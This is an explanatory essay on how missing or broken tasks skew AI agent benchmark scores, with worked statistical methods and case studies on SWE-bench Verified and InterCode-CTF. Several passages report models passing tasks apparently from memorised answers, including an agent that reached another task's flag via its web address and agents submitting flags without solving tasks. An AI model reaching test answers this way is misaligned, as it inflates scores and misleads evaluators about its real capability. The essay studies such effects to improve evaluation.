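Anthropic found its 11 incompatible tasks by checking whether each task's reference solution passed the tests, so Claude's own results could not affect which tasks were excluded. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) reports a main score that counts the 11 as failures, to match the official leaderboard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% on the 489 tasks that worked, which is equivalent to 62.3% of all 500.

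Anthropic also reported 70.3%, on the 489 tasks only, for a more elaborate set-up that makes several attempts and chooses the most promising one. Brand and Denain cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% as an example of how much a custom harness can add. When both set-ups are scored on the 489 tasks, the rise is 6.6 points instead of 7.9, so the change of denominator accounts for about a sixth of the apparent improvement.

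### GPT-5's launch score

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. A note under the chart said that the score omitted 23 problems "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". The 74.9% is therefore a share of 477 tasks, or about 357 successes. (No whole number of successes gives exactly 74.9%, so the figure is probably an average over several runs.)

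GPT-5's score on the full set would be 71.5% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it solved them all. These worst-case bounds are 4.6 points apart.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 with a score of 74.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) says that this score covers all 500 tasks, while OpenAI's scores cover 477. GPT-5's apparent lead was 0.4 points, less than a tenth of the width of its range. GPT-5 needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks to stay ahead on the full set. At its usual success rate it would have solved about 17, so the lead depended on one or two tasks that OpenAI had not scored.

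In September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) said that the company had repaired its system and now reported results on all 500 tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gave GPT-5 a score of 72.8% on the full set, which is within the range of 71.5% to 76.1% and below Claude Opus 4.1's score.

The missing tasks may not account for the whole drop of 2.1 points. At launch OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions, and it may not have used that prompt in November. Two points is also within the variation that researchers have found between repeated runs of the same agent. If the missing tasks did explain the whole drop, GPT-5 would have solved only about seven of the 23, which would make them much harder than average.

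Results from other harnesses don't support a lead for GPT-5 either. In August 2025 the benchmark's team ran GPT-5 in a simple harness and found it level with Claude Sonnet 4 and behind Claude Opus 4 (SWE-bench, 2025). Vals AI also used a simple harness, and the 69% it measured is 3.8 points below OpenAI's November figure for the same 500 tasks, so the choice of harness may have mattered more than the 23 exclusions.

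### Flawed tests in the tasks that ran

A complete set of scores can be misleading if the tests are wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

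In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and could reject a correct repair. The tests for one pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so an agent that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. One came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and its tests check all three, but its description covers only one.

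The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and that is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid, after inspecting 40 that leading agents had failed.

Flawed tests can distort a score much more than Epoch AI's exclusions do. If an agent fails all 82 flawed tasks and solves 80% of the other 418, it scores 66.9% on the full set, 13 points lower than it would without the flawed tasks.

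Recent models don't fail them all, however. Claude Opus 5's score of 97% means it passed 485 tasks, and unless someone has repaired the tests, at least 67 of those are tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. OpenAI suggests, plausibly, that the tasks or their solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1.

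Flawed tests therefore make a model that has not seen the answers look less capable than it is, and familiarity with the answers can inflate a model's score. Counting the missing tasks in the denominator would fix neither problem. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the set, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

### Differences between repeated runs

Scores also change when no tasks are left out. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, with two settings for each combination. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each configuration, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in one configuration.

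Half of the configurations used a temperature of zero, which should make a model choose the same words every time. The scores still varied, because the software that runs a large model introduces small numerical differences. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions.

This variation is much larger than both the 0.1-point difference that Epoch AI's exclusions made to GPT-5 Mini's score and GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1. The three models in the experiment were weaker than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the exact range may not apply to those two. But even on identical tasks, a 0.4-point lead based on one run each would be meaningful only if the agents' scores were unusually stable between runs.

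An evaluator can reduce the variation between runs by repeating the test and averaging the scores. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was about 1.5 points for many configurations. Averaging ten runs would reduce that to about half a point. Averaging does not reduce the bias from missing tasks, because the same tasks are missing every time. A one-point bias that is hard to distinguish from random variation in a single run could therefore be the larger source of error after ten runs.

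### Checks an evaluator can make

Difficulty labels are the easiest evidence to get about excluded tasks, because they exist before any model runs. If all 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's launch score had been in the easiest group, it would have solved about 19 of them, going by success rates from Vals AI. If all had been in the group that takes one to four hours, it would have solved about six. Its score on the full set would then be between 72.7% and 75.3%, which is narrower than the bounds of 71.5% and 76.1%. This narrower range is only an estimate, because the success rates come from a different harness. The labels for all 500 tasks are public, so anyone can look up the actual mix of difficulties.

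Difficulty labels can also help show whether a score changed for reasons other than the mix of easy and hard tasks. When OpenAI filtered out flawed tasks to create SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2%. If only the mix had changed, success rates within each difficulty group would have stayed the same. They rose, so the rejected tasks had been harder for agents than other tasks with the same label, and weighting by difficulty could not have predicted the effect of removing them.

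The labels are rough because they record how long a reviewer thought the repair would take. METR, a research group that tests AI models, timed engineers on a few of the tasks. Brand and Denain report that four repairs labeled under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Measured times are better evidence than estimates, but four tasks are too few to recalibrate the labels, and the engineers may not have known the code well. Another measure, available for every task, is the size of the original repair, which averages five changed lines in the group under 15 minutes, 14 in the next group and 50 in the group from one to four hours.

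A task's difficulty for people may also have little effect on whether a model solves it. GPT-5's success rate falls from 84% to 26% between the first and third groups, but the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the first group and every task in the third. The labels are almost no help in predicting which tasks a model like that would fail.

Results from another harness are more direct evidence, particularly for the same model. The evaluator should compare the model's success rates on the excluded tasks and the other tasks within that harness, as Epoch AI did for GPT-5 Mini. Comparing the success rate on the excluded tasks with the score from the original harness would mix the effect of the tasks with the effect of the software. The evaluator should also confirm that the reference solution passes in the second harness, because a failure there may come from the same broken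 package.

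## Bounds and imputation for tasks that were never run

Difficulty labels and results from other harnesses can suggest how an agent would have done on tasks it never ran, but the evaluator still has to turn that evidence into a score. The evaluator can report the full range of scores that the missing results allow, or predict the missing results and report a single estimate.

A hypothetical evaluation with 100 planned tasks shows how much the answers can differ. Its designers labelled 50 tasks easy and 50 hard before any agent tried them.

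| Difficulty | Planned | Ran | Solved | Success rate on run tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 48 | 36 | 75% |
| Hard | 50 | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 44 | 55% |

The harness could not run the other 20 tasks, of which two are easy and 18 are hard.

### Worst-case bounds

If the agent would have failed all 20 missing tasks, its true rate is 44%. If it would have solved them all, its true rate is 64%. With *S* tasks solved and *U* unrun out of *N* planned,

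*S*/*N* ≤ true rate ≤ (*S* + *U*)/*N*.

The distance between the bounds is *U*/*N*, the share of tasks that did not run.

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them by separating what the data reveal from what they don't. In the example,

true rate = 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × (rate on unrun tasks).

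The results determine everything except the success rate on the tasks that were never run, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Those extremes give overall success rates of 44% and 64%. No narrower range is justified without a further assumption. Repeating the 80 runnable tasks would not bring the bounds closer together.

Calculating bounds separately for each difficulty group shows that the true rate is much less certain on the hard tasks. It is between 16% and 52% on those tasks, compared with between 72% and 76% on the easy ones.

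Some AI evaluators already report bounds like these. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a test of image recognition, gives them for all 500 scheduled images. A GPT model had one missing response, so its bounds on one task were 51.4% and 51.6%. An invalid answer counts as wrong under both bounds because the model did respond.

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on 24 everyday, business and technical tasks under several conditions, with 72 runs per model. If the server or the agent software fails, they repeat the run once. If the repeat also produces no valid score, they report two success rates, one that counts the run as a failure and one that counts it as a success. They treat a run that uses up its budget as an ordinary failure. All 1,080 runs eventually had a score, so the two rates were always equal. One unscorable task out of 24 would have made them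 differ by 4.2 percentage points.

The rule covers only the runs that an evaluator classifies as unscorable. One of the 15 models, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, reached its goal in none of its 72 runs. In 60 of them, its last message was an attempted tool call in a format that the server software did not recognise. Zhu and colleagues score these runs as failures, which is reasonable for the model and software they tested together. To find out what the model could do with compatible software, an evaluator would have to treat the 60 runs as unknown, and the bounds on its success rate would be 0% and 83%.

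### Assumptions that narrow the range

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. In the example, an evaluator can choose from a range of assumptions about the 20 unrun tasks.

| Assumption about the unrun tasks | True rate |
|---|---|
| None | 44% to 64% |
| The agent would do no better on them than on the 80 that ran | 44% to 55% |
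| The agent would do no better on them than on run tasks of the same difficulty | 44% to 50% |
| The agent would do equally well on them as on run tasks of the same difficulty | 50% |
| The agent would do equally well on them as on the 80 that ran | 55% |
| The agent would fail them all | 44% |

The runnable-task rate of 55% equals the true rate only if the agent would have solved 11 of the 20 missing tasks. That seems unlikely, because 18 of the 20 are hard and the agent solved a quarter of the hard tasks it tried.

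Reweighting by difficulty weights each group by its share of the planned set: 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 25% = 50%. In effect, this assumes that the agent would have solved six of the missing tasks. The estimate is right if tasks are missing at random within each difficulty group. It is too high if the hard tasks that could not run were harder than those that could.

Reweighting can't help when a whole group is missing. If none of the 50 hard tasks had run, the bounds would be 36% and 88%. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) includes a check for this problem in its method for comparing two agents before all the results are in. The method declares a result only after each group of tasks has appeared roughly in proportion to its size. For 80 results from the invented set, the formula requires 40 from each difficulty group, so 32 hard tasks would be too few. But the check counts only tasks with results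 from both agents, so an evaluator would have to apply it to the planned set to detect tasks that a harness can't run.

Records of why each task is missing can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) develops this idea for a study in Malawi in which people's HIV status was missing for different reasons. Suppose that 12 of the unrun hard tasks needed a browser, and that a packaging fault stopped the other eight, two easy and six hard. An evaluator might accept that the fault was unrelated to how the agent would have performed, and assume nothing about the browser tasks. The evaluator would then expect the agent to solve three of the eight, and the range would become 47% to 59%.

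Manski thinks the assumption that data are missing at random is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. AI evaluators are often better placed than the survey researchers he has in mind, because they may be able to tell from a log exactly why a task did not run, but they still don't know how the agent would have done on it.

A second harness can narrow the bounds if the evaluator assumes that the choice of harness doesn't affect results on the tasks it can run. Suppose another evaluator publishes only totals for the same agent and task set, with 50 solved out of 75 run. Those results put the true rate between 50% and 75%. It must also lie within the first harness's range, so it is between 50% and 64%. But harnesses often affect scores on the tasks they run, so this assumption is much stronger than it looks.

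### Multiple imputation

Reweighting produces a single score that doesn't show how uncertain the missing results are. Multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin developed, fills in the missing results many times and measures how much the score varies.

The evaluator first estimates how often the agent solves each kind of task and how uncertain that estimate is. If the agent solves eight of 32 hard tasks, the estimated rate is 25%, but 15% or 35% would also be compatible with the data. The evaluator then draws a plausible rate for each difficulty group, perhaps 71% for easy tasks and 31% for hard ones. Each missing task is filled in with a random success or failure at the rate for its group. This might add one easy success and six hard ones, for a score of 51%. The next round might draw rates of 78% and 22% and give a score of 49%.

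After many rounds, the scores average about 50%, and about 95% of them lie between 46% and 55%. (This calculation treats every success rate as equally likely before the evaluation.)

If the 100 tasks are themselves a random sample from a larger pool, the evaluator also has to allow for the choice of tasks. Rubin's rule for combining the two sources of uncertainty is

total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*,

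where *W* is the average sampling variance of the completed scores, *B* is the variance between them, and *m* is the number of rounds. Here the sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the missing results add 2.4. With 20 rounds, the combined figure is about 5.6 points.

The missing tasks seem to add little uncertainty only because the evaluator assumed the agent would do equally well on run and unrun tasks of the same difficulty. If the agent would have failed all 18 missing hard tasks, the true rate would be between 44% and 46%, at or below the bottom of the 95% range. Running more rounds makes the average more stable but does not test this assumption.

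Multiple imputation is most useful when evaluators have many facts about each task, such as its source, its expected length and the tools it needs. A statistical model can use all of these at once, whereas a table with a row for every combination would soon have empty rows. The method fails when the recorded facts don't explain the exclusions, or when no similar task ran. The software can still fill the gaps by extrapolating from other kinds of task, but the completed scores may be wrong even if they agree closely with one another.

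### Item response models

Labels such as "hard" treat very different tasks as equivalent. Item response models, which come from educational testing, instead estimate a difficulty for each task from how a range of test-takers did on it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply them to coding agents. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)),

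where *θ* is the agent's ability and *β* is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the agent has a 50% chance.

In the invented evaluation, an ability of 0 and difficulties of −1.1 for easy tasks and 1.1 for hard ones reproduce the success rates of 75% and 25%. Suppose other agents have attempted the missing tasks in other harnesses, and their results give nine of the 18 missing hard tasks a difficulty of 1.1 and the other nine a difficulty of 2.5. The agent has about an 8% chance of solving each task at 2.5. On average, it would solve between four and five of the 20 missing tasks, which gives an overall score of 48%, slightly below the reweighted estimate.

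When every agent has attempted every task, the model adds little to the ranking. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits the model to results on 250 security tasks that each agent tried four times, and the estimated abilities rank the agents in the same order as their pass@1 scores. But the model also places tasks and agents on a common scale. It estimates that the strongest agent would solve 66 of the tasks less than half the time, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78.

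If no agent has run a task, its difficulty has to be estimated from other information. Ge and colleagues predict it from the task description, reference solution, tests and surrounding code. They measure accuracy by how often their method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1.

| Benchmark | Random tasks withheld | Whole benchmark withheld | Model fitted to all results |
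|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.70 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| GSO (making software faster) | 0.79 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.91 to 0.92 |

Predictions were worse when Ge and colleagues withheld a whole benchmark, which is the closest of their experiments to losing an entire kind of task. Even the better figures should give an evaluator little reassurance, because they measure only how well the method sorts successes from failures. An evaluator with missing tasks needs the average probability to be right, and a method could sort perfectly while making every probability too high.

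Item response models usually assume that an agent's results depend on a single ability, and that once this ability is known, success on one task does not help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that the second assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. The first is doubtful when a harness excludes every task that needs a browser, because an agent's skill at command-line puzzles may be a poor predictor of its skill on websites.

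Ge and colleagues estimate one ability for the model and another for the harness, then add them to predict results for new pairings. This works well on SWE-bench Verified, with an accuracy of 0.93. But a single number for the harness can't represent a missing tool, because lowering that number makes every task somewhat harder. Without a browser, website tasks are impossible but cryptography puzzles are unaffected.

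Faults in the tasks may also affect the difficulty estimates. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that estimated difficulty can reflect whether a task is feasible and how strict its grader is. If the same broken package caused the missing tasks to fail in other harnesses, and evaluators scored those failures as zeros, the model would assign the tasks very high difficulty.

### Missing scores on whole benchmarks

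Researchers face a larger version of this problem when they combine results from several benchmarks, since few models have a score on every one. In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) criticise the usual practice of dropping models or benchmarks with missing scores, because this can bias the comparison.

Himmi and colleagues use rankings instead. Suppose model A beats model B on a benchmark that model C never ran. C could be first, second or third, and they give each possibility equal weight. C beats A in one of these three orders and beats B in two, so it gets 1/3 of a win over A and 2/3 of a win over B. They add up these fractions across all the benchmarks to produce a final ranking.

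Equal weighting is reasonable if C's absence is unrelated to how well it would have done. If its developer skipped the benchmark because early results were poor, the method ranks C too high. The method also ranks models without estimating their success rates, so it can't show whether a score is above a fixed level.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict missing scores. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23.3% of the possible scores, and found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation. When they hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 percentage points.

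That may be accurate enough to decide which benchmarks are worth running, but it is a poor substitute for running most of a benchmark. The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's launch score on SWE-bench Verified left worst-case bounds that were also 4.6 points apart. Without any prediction, the midpoint of those bounds could be wrong by at most 2.3 points.

The accuracy tests also rely on scores that people chose to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented. A method that recovers hidden scores from this collection may do worse on scores that nobody produced, particularly if they are missing because of poor performance.

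In their experiments, removing all the other benchmarks on the same topic as the target benchmark had no detectable effect on the predictions. Removing benchmarks whose scores closely tracked the target's made the predictions worse, as did removing most of the other models' scores on the target itself. An evaluator who has lost every task labelled "web security" should therefore check whether any remaining tasks have similar patterns of success and failure across agents, because those tasks can help predict the missing results even if their labels differ.

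More sophisticated methods don't necessarily improve the predictions. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that one flexible method was not significantly better than a simple linear prediction, and that a pretrained model designed to fill in tables was far worse.

### Tipping-point analysis

An evaluator can also work out what the missing results would have to be to overturn the conclusion, which statisticians call tipping-point analysis. Suppose the conclusion depends on whether the invented agent's true rate reaches 60%. It has solved 44 tasks, so it would need to solve 16 of the 20 unrun ones.

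That is a success rate of 80% on the missing tasks, compared with 55% on the tasks that ran. The difference is larger for hard tasks. If the agent solved both missing easy tasks, it would still need to solve 14 of the 18 missing hard ones, or 78%, after solving only 25% of the hard tasks it tried. Even if it solved the missing tasks at the same rate as the easy ones, it would be expected to solve 15 and finish at 59%.

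By contrast, GPT-5 could have done slightly worse on its missing tasks than on the rest and still kept its narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.1.

Whether 16 out of 20 is plausible depends on what the missing tasks are. If they couldn't run because of old software packages, there is no obvious reason the agent would find them so much easier than other tasks with the same label. If they need a browser, the labels are less reliable indicators of how hard the agent will find them. A website puzzle that takes a person hours of clicking might be quick for an agent with the right tool, and tasks a basic harness can't run are sometimes among the easiest in a set, as in InfraBench.

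If a similar agent running in a harness with a browser solved 15 of the 18 hard tasks, the 60% is plausible. If the best agent anywhere has solved only 6 of them, and the reference solutions work, 60% is unlikely. Readers can make these comparisons only if the evaluator publishes the names of the missing tasks.

If the agent's success rates of 75% and 25% also applied to the missing tasks, its chance of reaching the tipping point by solving at least 16 of them would be about two in a million. This estimate is only valid if those rates apply to tasks the harness could not run, and whether they do is the open question.

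### Adding sampling error

The bounds of 44% and 64% treat the 44 successes as exact, but the agent might have solved 41 or 48 tasks in another run. The standard error, which measures this kind of variation, is about 4.5 percentage points. A simple way to allow for it is to extend each bound outward by 1.96 standard errors, as in an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which gives a range from 35% to 73%.

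*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) shows that this range is wider than it needs to be. Like an earlier method by Horowitz and Manski, the range covers the whole span between the bounds with at least 95% confidence, but a reader usually wants an interval that covers the true rate. The true rate can't be close to both bounds at once. If it is 64%, the interval could lie entirely above it only if chance raised the estimated lower bound by more than 20 points, or over four standard errors. The evaluator can ignore that possibility and allow the whole 5% risk of error at the other end. Each bound then needs a margin of only 1.645 standard errors, and the interval runs from 37% to 71%.

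This shortcut would give absurd results when very few tasks are missing. With complete results, the correct multiplier is 1.96. If it dropped to 1.645 as soon as one task went missing, losing a task would appear to make the estimate more precise. Imbens and Manski therefore use a multiplier *C* that changes gradually and satisfies

Φ(*C* + *w*/*s*) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95,

where *w* is the share of tasks unrun, *s* is the standard error and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With 20 tasks missing out of 100, *C* is 1.645. With one missing, it is about 1.87.

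Imbens and Manski treat the data as a random sample from a larger population, which fits an evaluation whose designers drew tasks at random from a pool. If the reader cares only about these 100 tasks, the variation comes from repeated runs. That variation is usually smaller, because tasks the agent always solves or always fails add nothing to it, so the interval is somewhat too wide.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found a hidden assumption in the more general version of the method, in which researchers must estimate the distance between the bounds. The problem does not arise when a harness can never run certain tasks, because the evaluator counts those tasks instead of estimating. It could arise if tasks drop out because of crashes that vary between runs.

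### Bounds on a difference between two agents

Comparing two agents makes the uncertainty larger. Suppose agent B attempts the same 80 tasks as the first agent, A, and solves 34. A leads by ten tasks, but neither agent has a result on the other 20. A might have solved all 20 while B failed them, or the reverse, so A's true rate minus B's is between −10 and +30 percentage points.

These bounds are 40 points apart, twice the distance for either agent alone. A task that neither agent ran could move the difference by one task in either direction. If only one agent's result is missing, the range for that task is half as wide. In general, the distance between the bounds is the sum of the two agents' unrun shares. Zhu and colleagues use the same logic to compare two conditions. For the lower bound, they count an unscorable run as a failure in one condition and a success in the other, and for the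 upper bound they do the opposite.

If the evaluator assumes that A would have solved at least as many of the missing tasks as B, the range for A's lead narrows considerably, to between 10 and 30 points.

Even without such an assumption, bounds on a difference can be informative when few results are missing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well language models predict the survey answers of 430 real people. It compares the models' errors under different conditions, allowing each missing answer to be anything from perfectly right to completely wrong. In 256 of 270 comparisons, the bounds showed which condition was better for the people in the sample. When the researchers also accounted for sampling error, only 102 comparisons had a clear direction.

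### Whether the bounds are too wide to be useful

A long-standing objection to worst-case bounds is that they can be too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but that by 1977 Cochran had decided the resulting margins of error were too large. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment often include zero, so they don't show whether the treatment helps.

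That second problem is much less serious for AI agents, because an evaluator can often get results for the same task with and without a tool. A patient can't both receive a drug and go without it, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means the bounds on the drug's effect are always 100 percentage points apart.

For a single success rate, the width of the bounds depends only on the share of tasks that were run. The width was 0.2 points in *Semantic Apertures* and 4.6 points for GPT-5. An evaluator who could run only the one InfraBench task that fits in a container would have bounds 92 points apart. That range is useless for choosing an agent, but it accurately reflects what one task out of 12 can show. In such cases, Manski advises accepting that the data don't support a strong conclusion.

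The critics are right that the extremes are often implausible and that bounds alone leave out useful evidence. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) makes this point about research on treatments, where two data sets can have identical bounds even though one contains much stronger evidence of an effect. The same can happen with agents. Suppose all 20 unrun tasks had been easy, and the agent had solved 27 of the 30 easy tasks that ran and 17 of the 50 hard ones. The total would still be 44, so the bounds would still be 44% and 64%, but the reweighted estimate would be 62% instead of 50%. Evaluators should therefore report a reweighted estimate next to the bounds, along with the assumption behind it.

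An evaluator can also use wide bounds to judge how much work would settle the question. The invented agent needs 16 of the 20 missing tasks to reach 60%, so five failures would rule out that score. If the evaluator repairs ten of the tasks and the agent solves three, the bounds narrow to 47% and 57%. If the evaluator chooses the ten at random, the agent's success rate on them is also a fair estimate of its rate on the other ten. If the evaluator instead repairs the quickest tasks to fix, the new bounds are still valid, but the remaining tasks may be harder.

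## Comparing success rates that rest on different tasks

When two evaluators drop different tasks from the same benchmark, their success rates measure performance on different tests. InterCode-CTF is a useful example because it is small and several groups have published results on it. It consists of 100 hacking exercises from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, since an agent had solved nearly all the runnable exercises by the end of 2024.

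### InterCode-CTF results from 2023 and 2024

The exercises run on InterCode, software in which an agent issues commands and sees their output. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) defines the success rate as the share of task episodes that end with full marks. A task that never starts has no episode, so it can drop out of the rate without anyone deciding to exclude it.

In the first published results, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 exercises. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists the results that followed. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, and EnIGMA, an agent with special tools for interactive programs, solved 72 of 100. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research then built an agent that solved 81 of 85, which they reported as 95%. The last column below gives worst-case bounds on all 100 exercises.

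| Agent | Solved | Success rate | Range on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 40/100 | 40% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.0 (2024) | 24/81 | 30% | 24% to 43% |
| EnIGMA (2024) | 72/100 | 72% | 72% |
| Palisade's agent (2024) | 81/85 | 95% | 81% to 96% |

Palisade's agent appears to lead EnIGMA by 23 percentage points. On all 100 tasks, its lead would be between 9 and 24 points, depending on how many of the 15 tasks it never tried it would have solved. On the 85 tasks Palisade's agent tried, EnIGMA solved between 57 and 72 (67% to 85%), depending on how many of its successes came from the other 15, so Palisade's agent is ahead on that set too.

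The reasons for the exclusions suggest that the lead is closer to 9 points than to 24. Twelve of the 15 tasks needed unavailable internet resources, and two needed the agent to view images. The last required information from a website's metadata, which no longer matched the stored answer. EnIGMA's results came out about three months before Palisade's. If the same resources were already unavailable, EnIGMA probably solved few or none of the 15, and its score on the other 85 would be close to 85%. The lead would then be nine tasks, or about 11 points, which is less than half the gap between the published percentages.

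### How the exclusions changed the mix

The 15 exclusions did not affect all types of exercise equally.

| Category | Dropped | GPT-4 (2023) | Palisade's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | 4 | 20/33 | 29/29 |
| Reverse engineering | 1 | 7/27 | 25/26 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 4/19 | 14/15 |
| Forensics | 3 | 7/15 | 10/12 |
| Binary exploitation | 3 | 0/4 | 1/1 |
| Web exploitation | 0 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

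(The paper prints the forensics result as 91%, but 10 out of 12 is 83%, and the counts add up to the right total.)

Binary exploitation, which means making a compiled program misbehave to the attacker's benefit, fell from four tasks to one. Turtayev and colleagues list it among the categories their agent had saturated, but a score of 100% on one task is very weak evidence for that. GPT-4 had also solved none of the original four tasks, so dropping three removes three known failures from GPT-4's record.

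### Disagreement about which tasks are broken

According to Turtayev and colleagues, DeepMind left out the same 15 tasks and seven more. That would leave 78 of the 100 tasks, but they give DeepMind's denominator as 81. Using 78 instead would raise Gemini's success rate only from 30% to 31%. However, because of the discrepancy, readers cannot tell from the paper exactly which tasks Gemini attempted.

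*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) excluded ten tasks. Seven needed picoCTF servers that had shut down, two needed the agent to view images, and one, Task 1, lacked files. Palisade had also excluded nine of them, all but Task 1, along with six tasks that Wei and colleagues kept.

Palisade had excluded five of those six tasks because they needed internet resources that were unavailable. The five may have worked in the newer set-up, or Wei and colleagues may not have noticed that they were broken. If all six were still impossible, no agent could have scored more than 84 out of 90, or 93%.

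By these lists, only 77 of the 100 tasks were in all three evaluations. Wei and colleagues also set aside 54 of their 90 tasks for improving their agents and tested on the other 36, so all the published results can be compared on at most 36 tasks.

Some faults never appear in a list of exclusions because evaluators repair them. Turtayev and colleagues, for example, corrected the format of the stored flag in Task 15. An agent tested before that correction could have found the flag and still received a zero, and its published total would still include that zero.

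### Where the rise to 95% came from

The change from 40% to 95% reflects the new denominator, a better agent and more attempts. Turtayev and colleagues reran GPT-4 with a simple method modelled on the original, which lets readers separate some of these effects.

| Result | Solved | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023 | 40/100 | 40% | |
| GPT-4 in Palisade's rerun, one attempt | 40/85 | 47% | +7 |
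| GPT-4 in Palisade's rerun, ten attempts | 53/85 | 62% | +15 |
| Palisade's best agent, five attempts | 81/85 | 95% | +33 |

GPT-4 solved 40 tasks both times, so the first increase comes entirely from the smaller denominator. The counts match partly by chance, since the agent's results varied between runs. Exclusions account for about 7 of the 55 percentage points between GPT-4 in 2023 and Palisade's best agent, but they could account for more than half of the apparent lead over EnIGMA.

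Repeated attempts complicate that comparison further. Wei and colleagues' summary of earlier work lists no repeated attempts for EnIGMA, while Palisade's agent had five tries at each task. In Palisade's simpler set-up, GPT-4 solved 13 more tasks with ten attempts than with one, and GPT-4o solved 17 more. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect with a smaller open model. Its average number of failures on their 36 test tasks fell from about 15 to 7 over ten attempts. A lead of nine tasks over EnIGMA could therefore come entirely from retries.

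Turtayev and colleagues also changed one feature of their best agent at a time. It solved three fewer tasks without the extra software packages, four fewer with 10 turns instead of 30, eight fewer with the original method of reading the model's commands, and ten fewer with the smaller GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. These losses can't be added together, because one feature may make up for the lack of another. Turtayev and colleagues also compared their agent designs before giving the two best ones repeated attempts. The best agent's result from that earlier stage would make a fairer comparison with EnIGMA than its 81 out of 85.

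Some of the successes may have come from memory. Turtayev and colleagues suspected this when an agent working on Task 16 used Task 54's web address and found that task's flag. They then asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which may just mean they were easy. If the best agent solved all nine and deserved credit for none of them, its total would fall from 81 to 72, the same as EnIGMA's. But EnIGMA's model may also have remembered some answers, so its total might need correcting too.

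Turtayev and colleagues conclude that earlier tests had not brought out the models' full ability. The rerun of GPT-4 supports this, because the same model solved 13 more tasks when it had more attempts, with the denominator unchanged.

### False zeros in AOS-Bench

Dropping the same tasks for every system can also change which system ranks first. AOS-Bench tests whether an agent can manage a stream of jobs arriving on one computer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five combinations of model and harness each task on its own, then released the same tasks over time on a machine with limited memory and processing power. They mainly compare how many points each system loses when it handles the tasks together.

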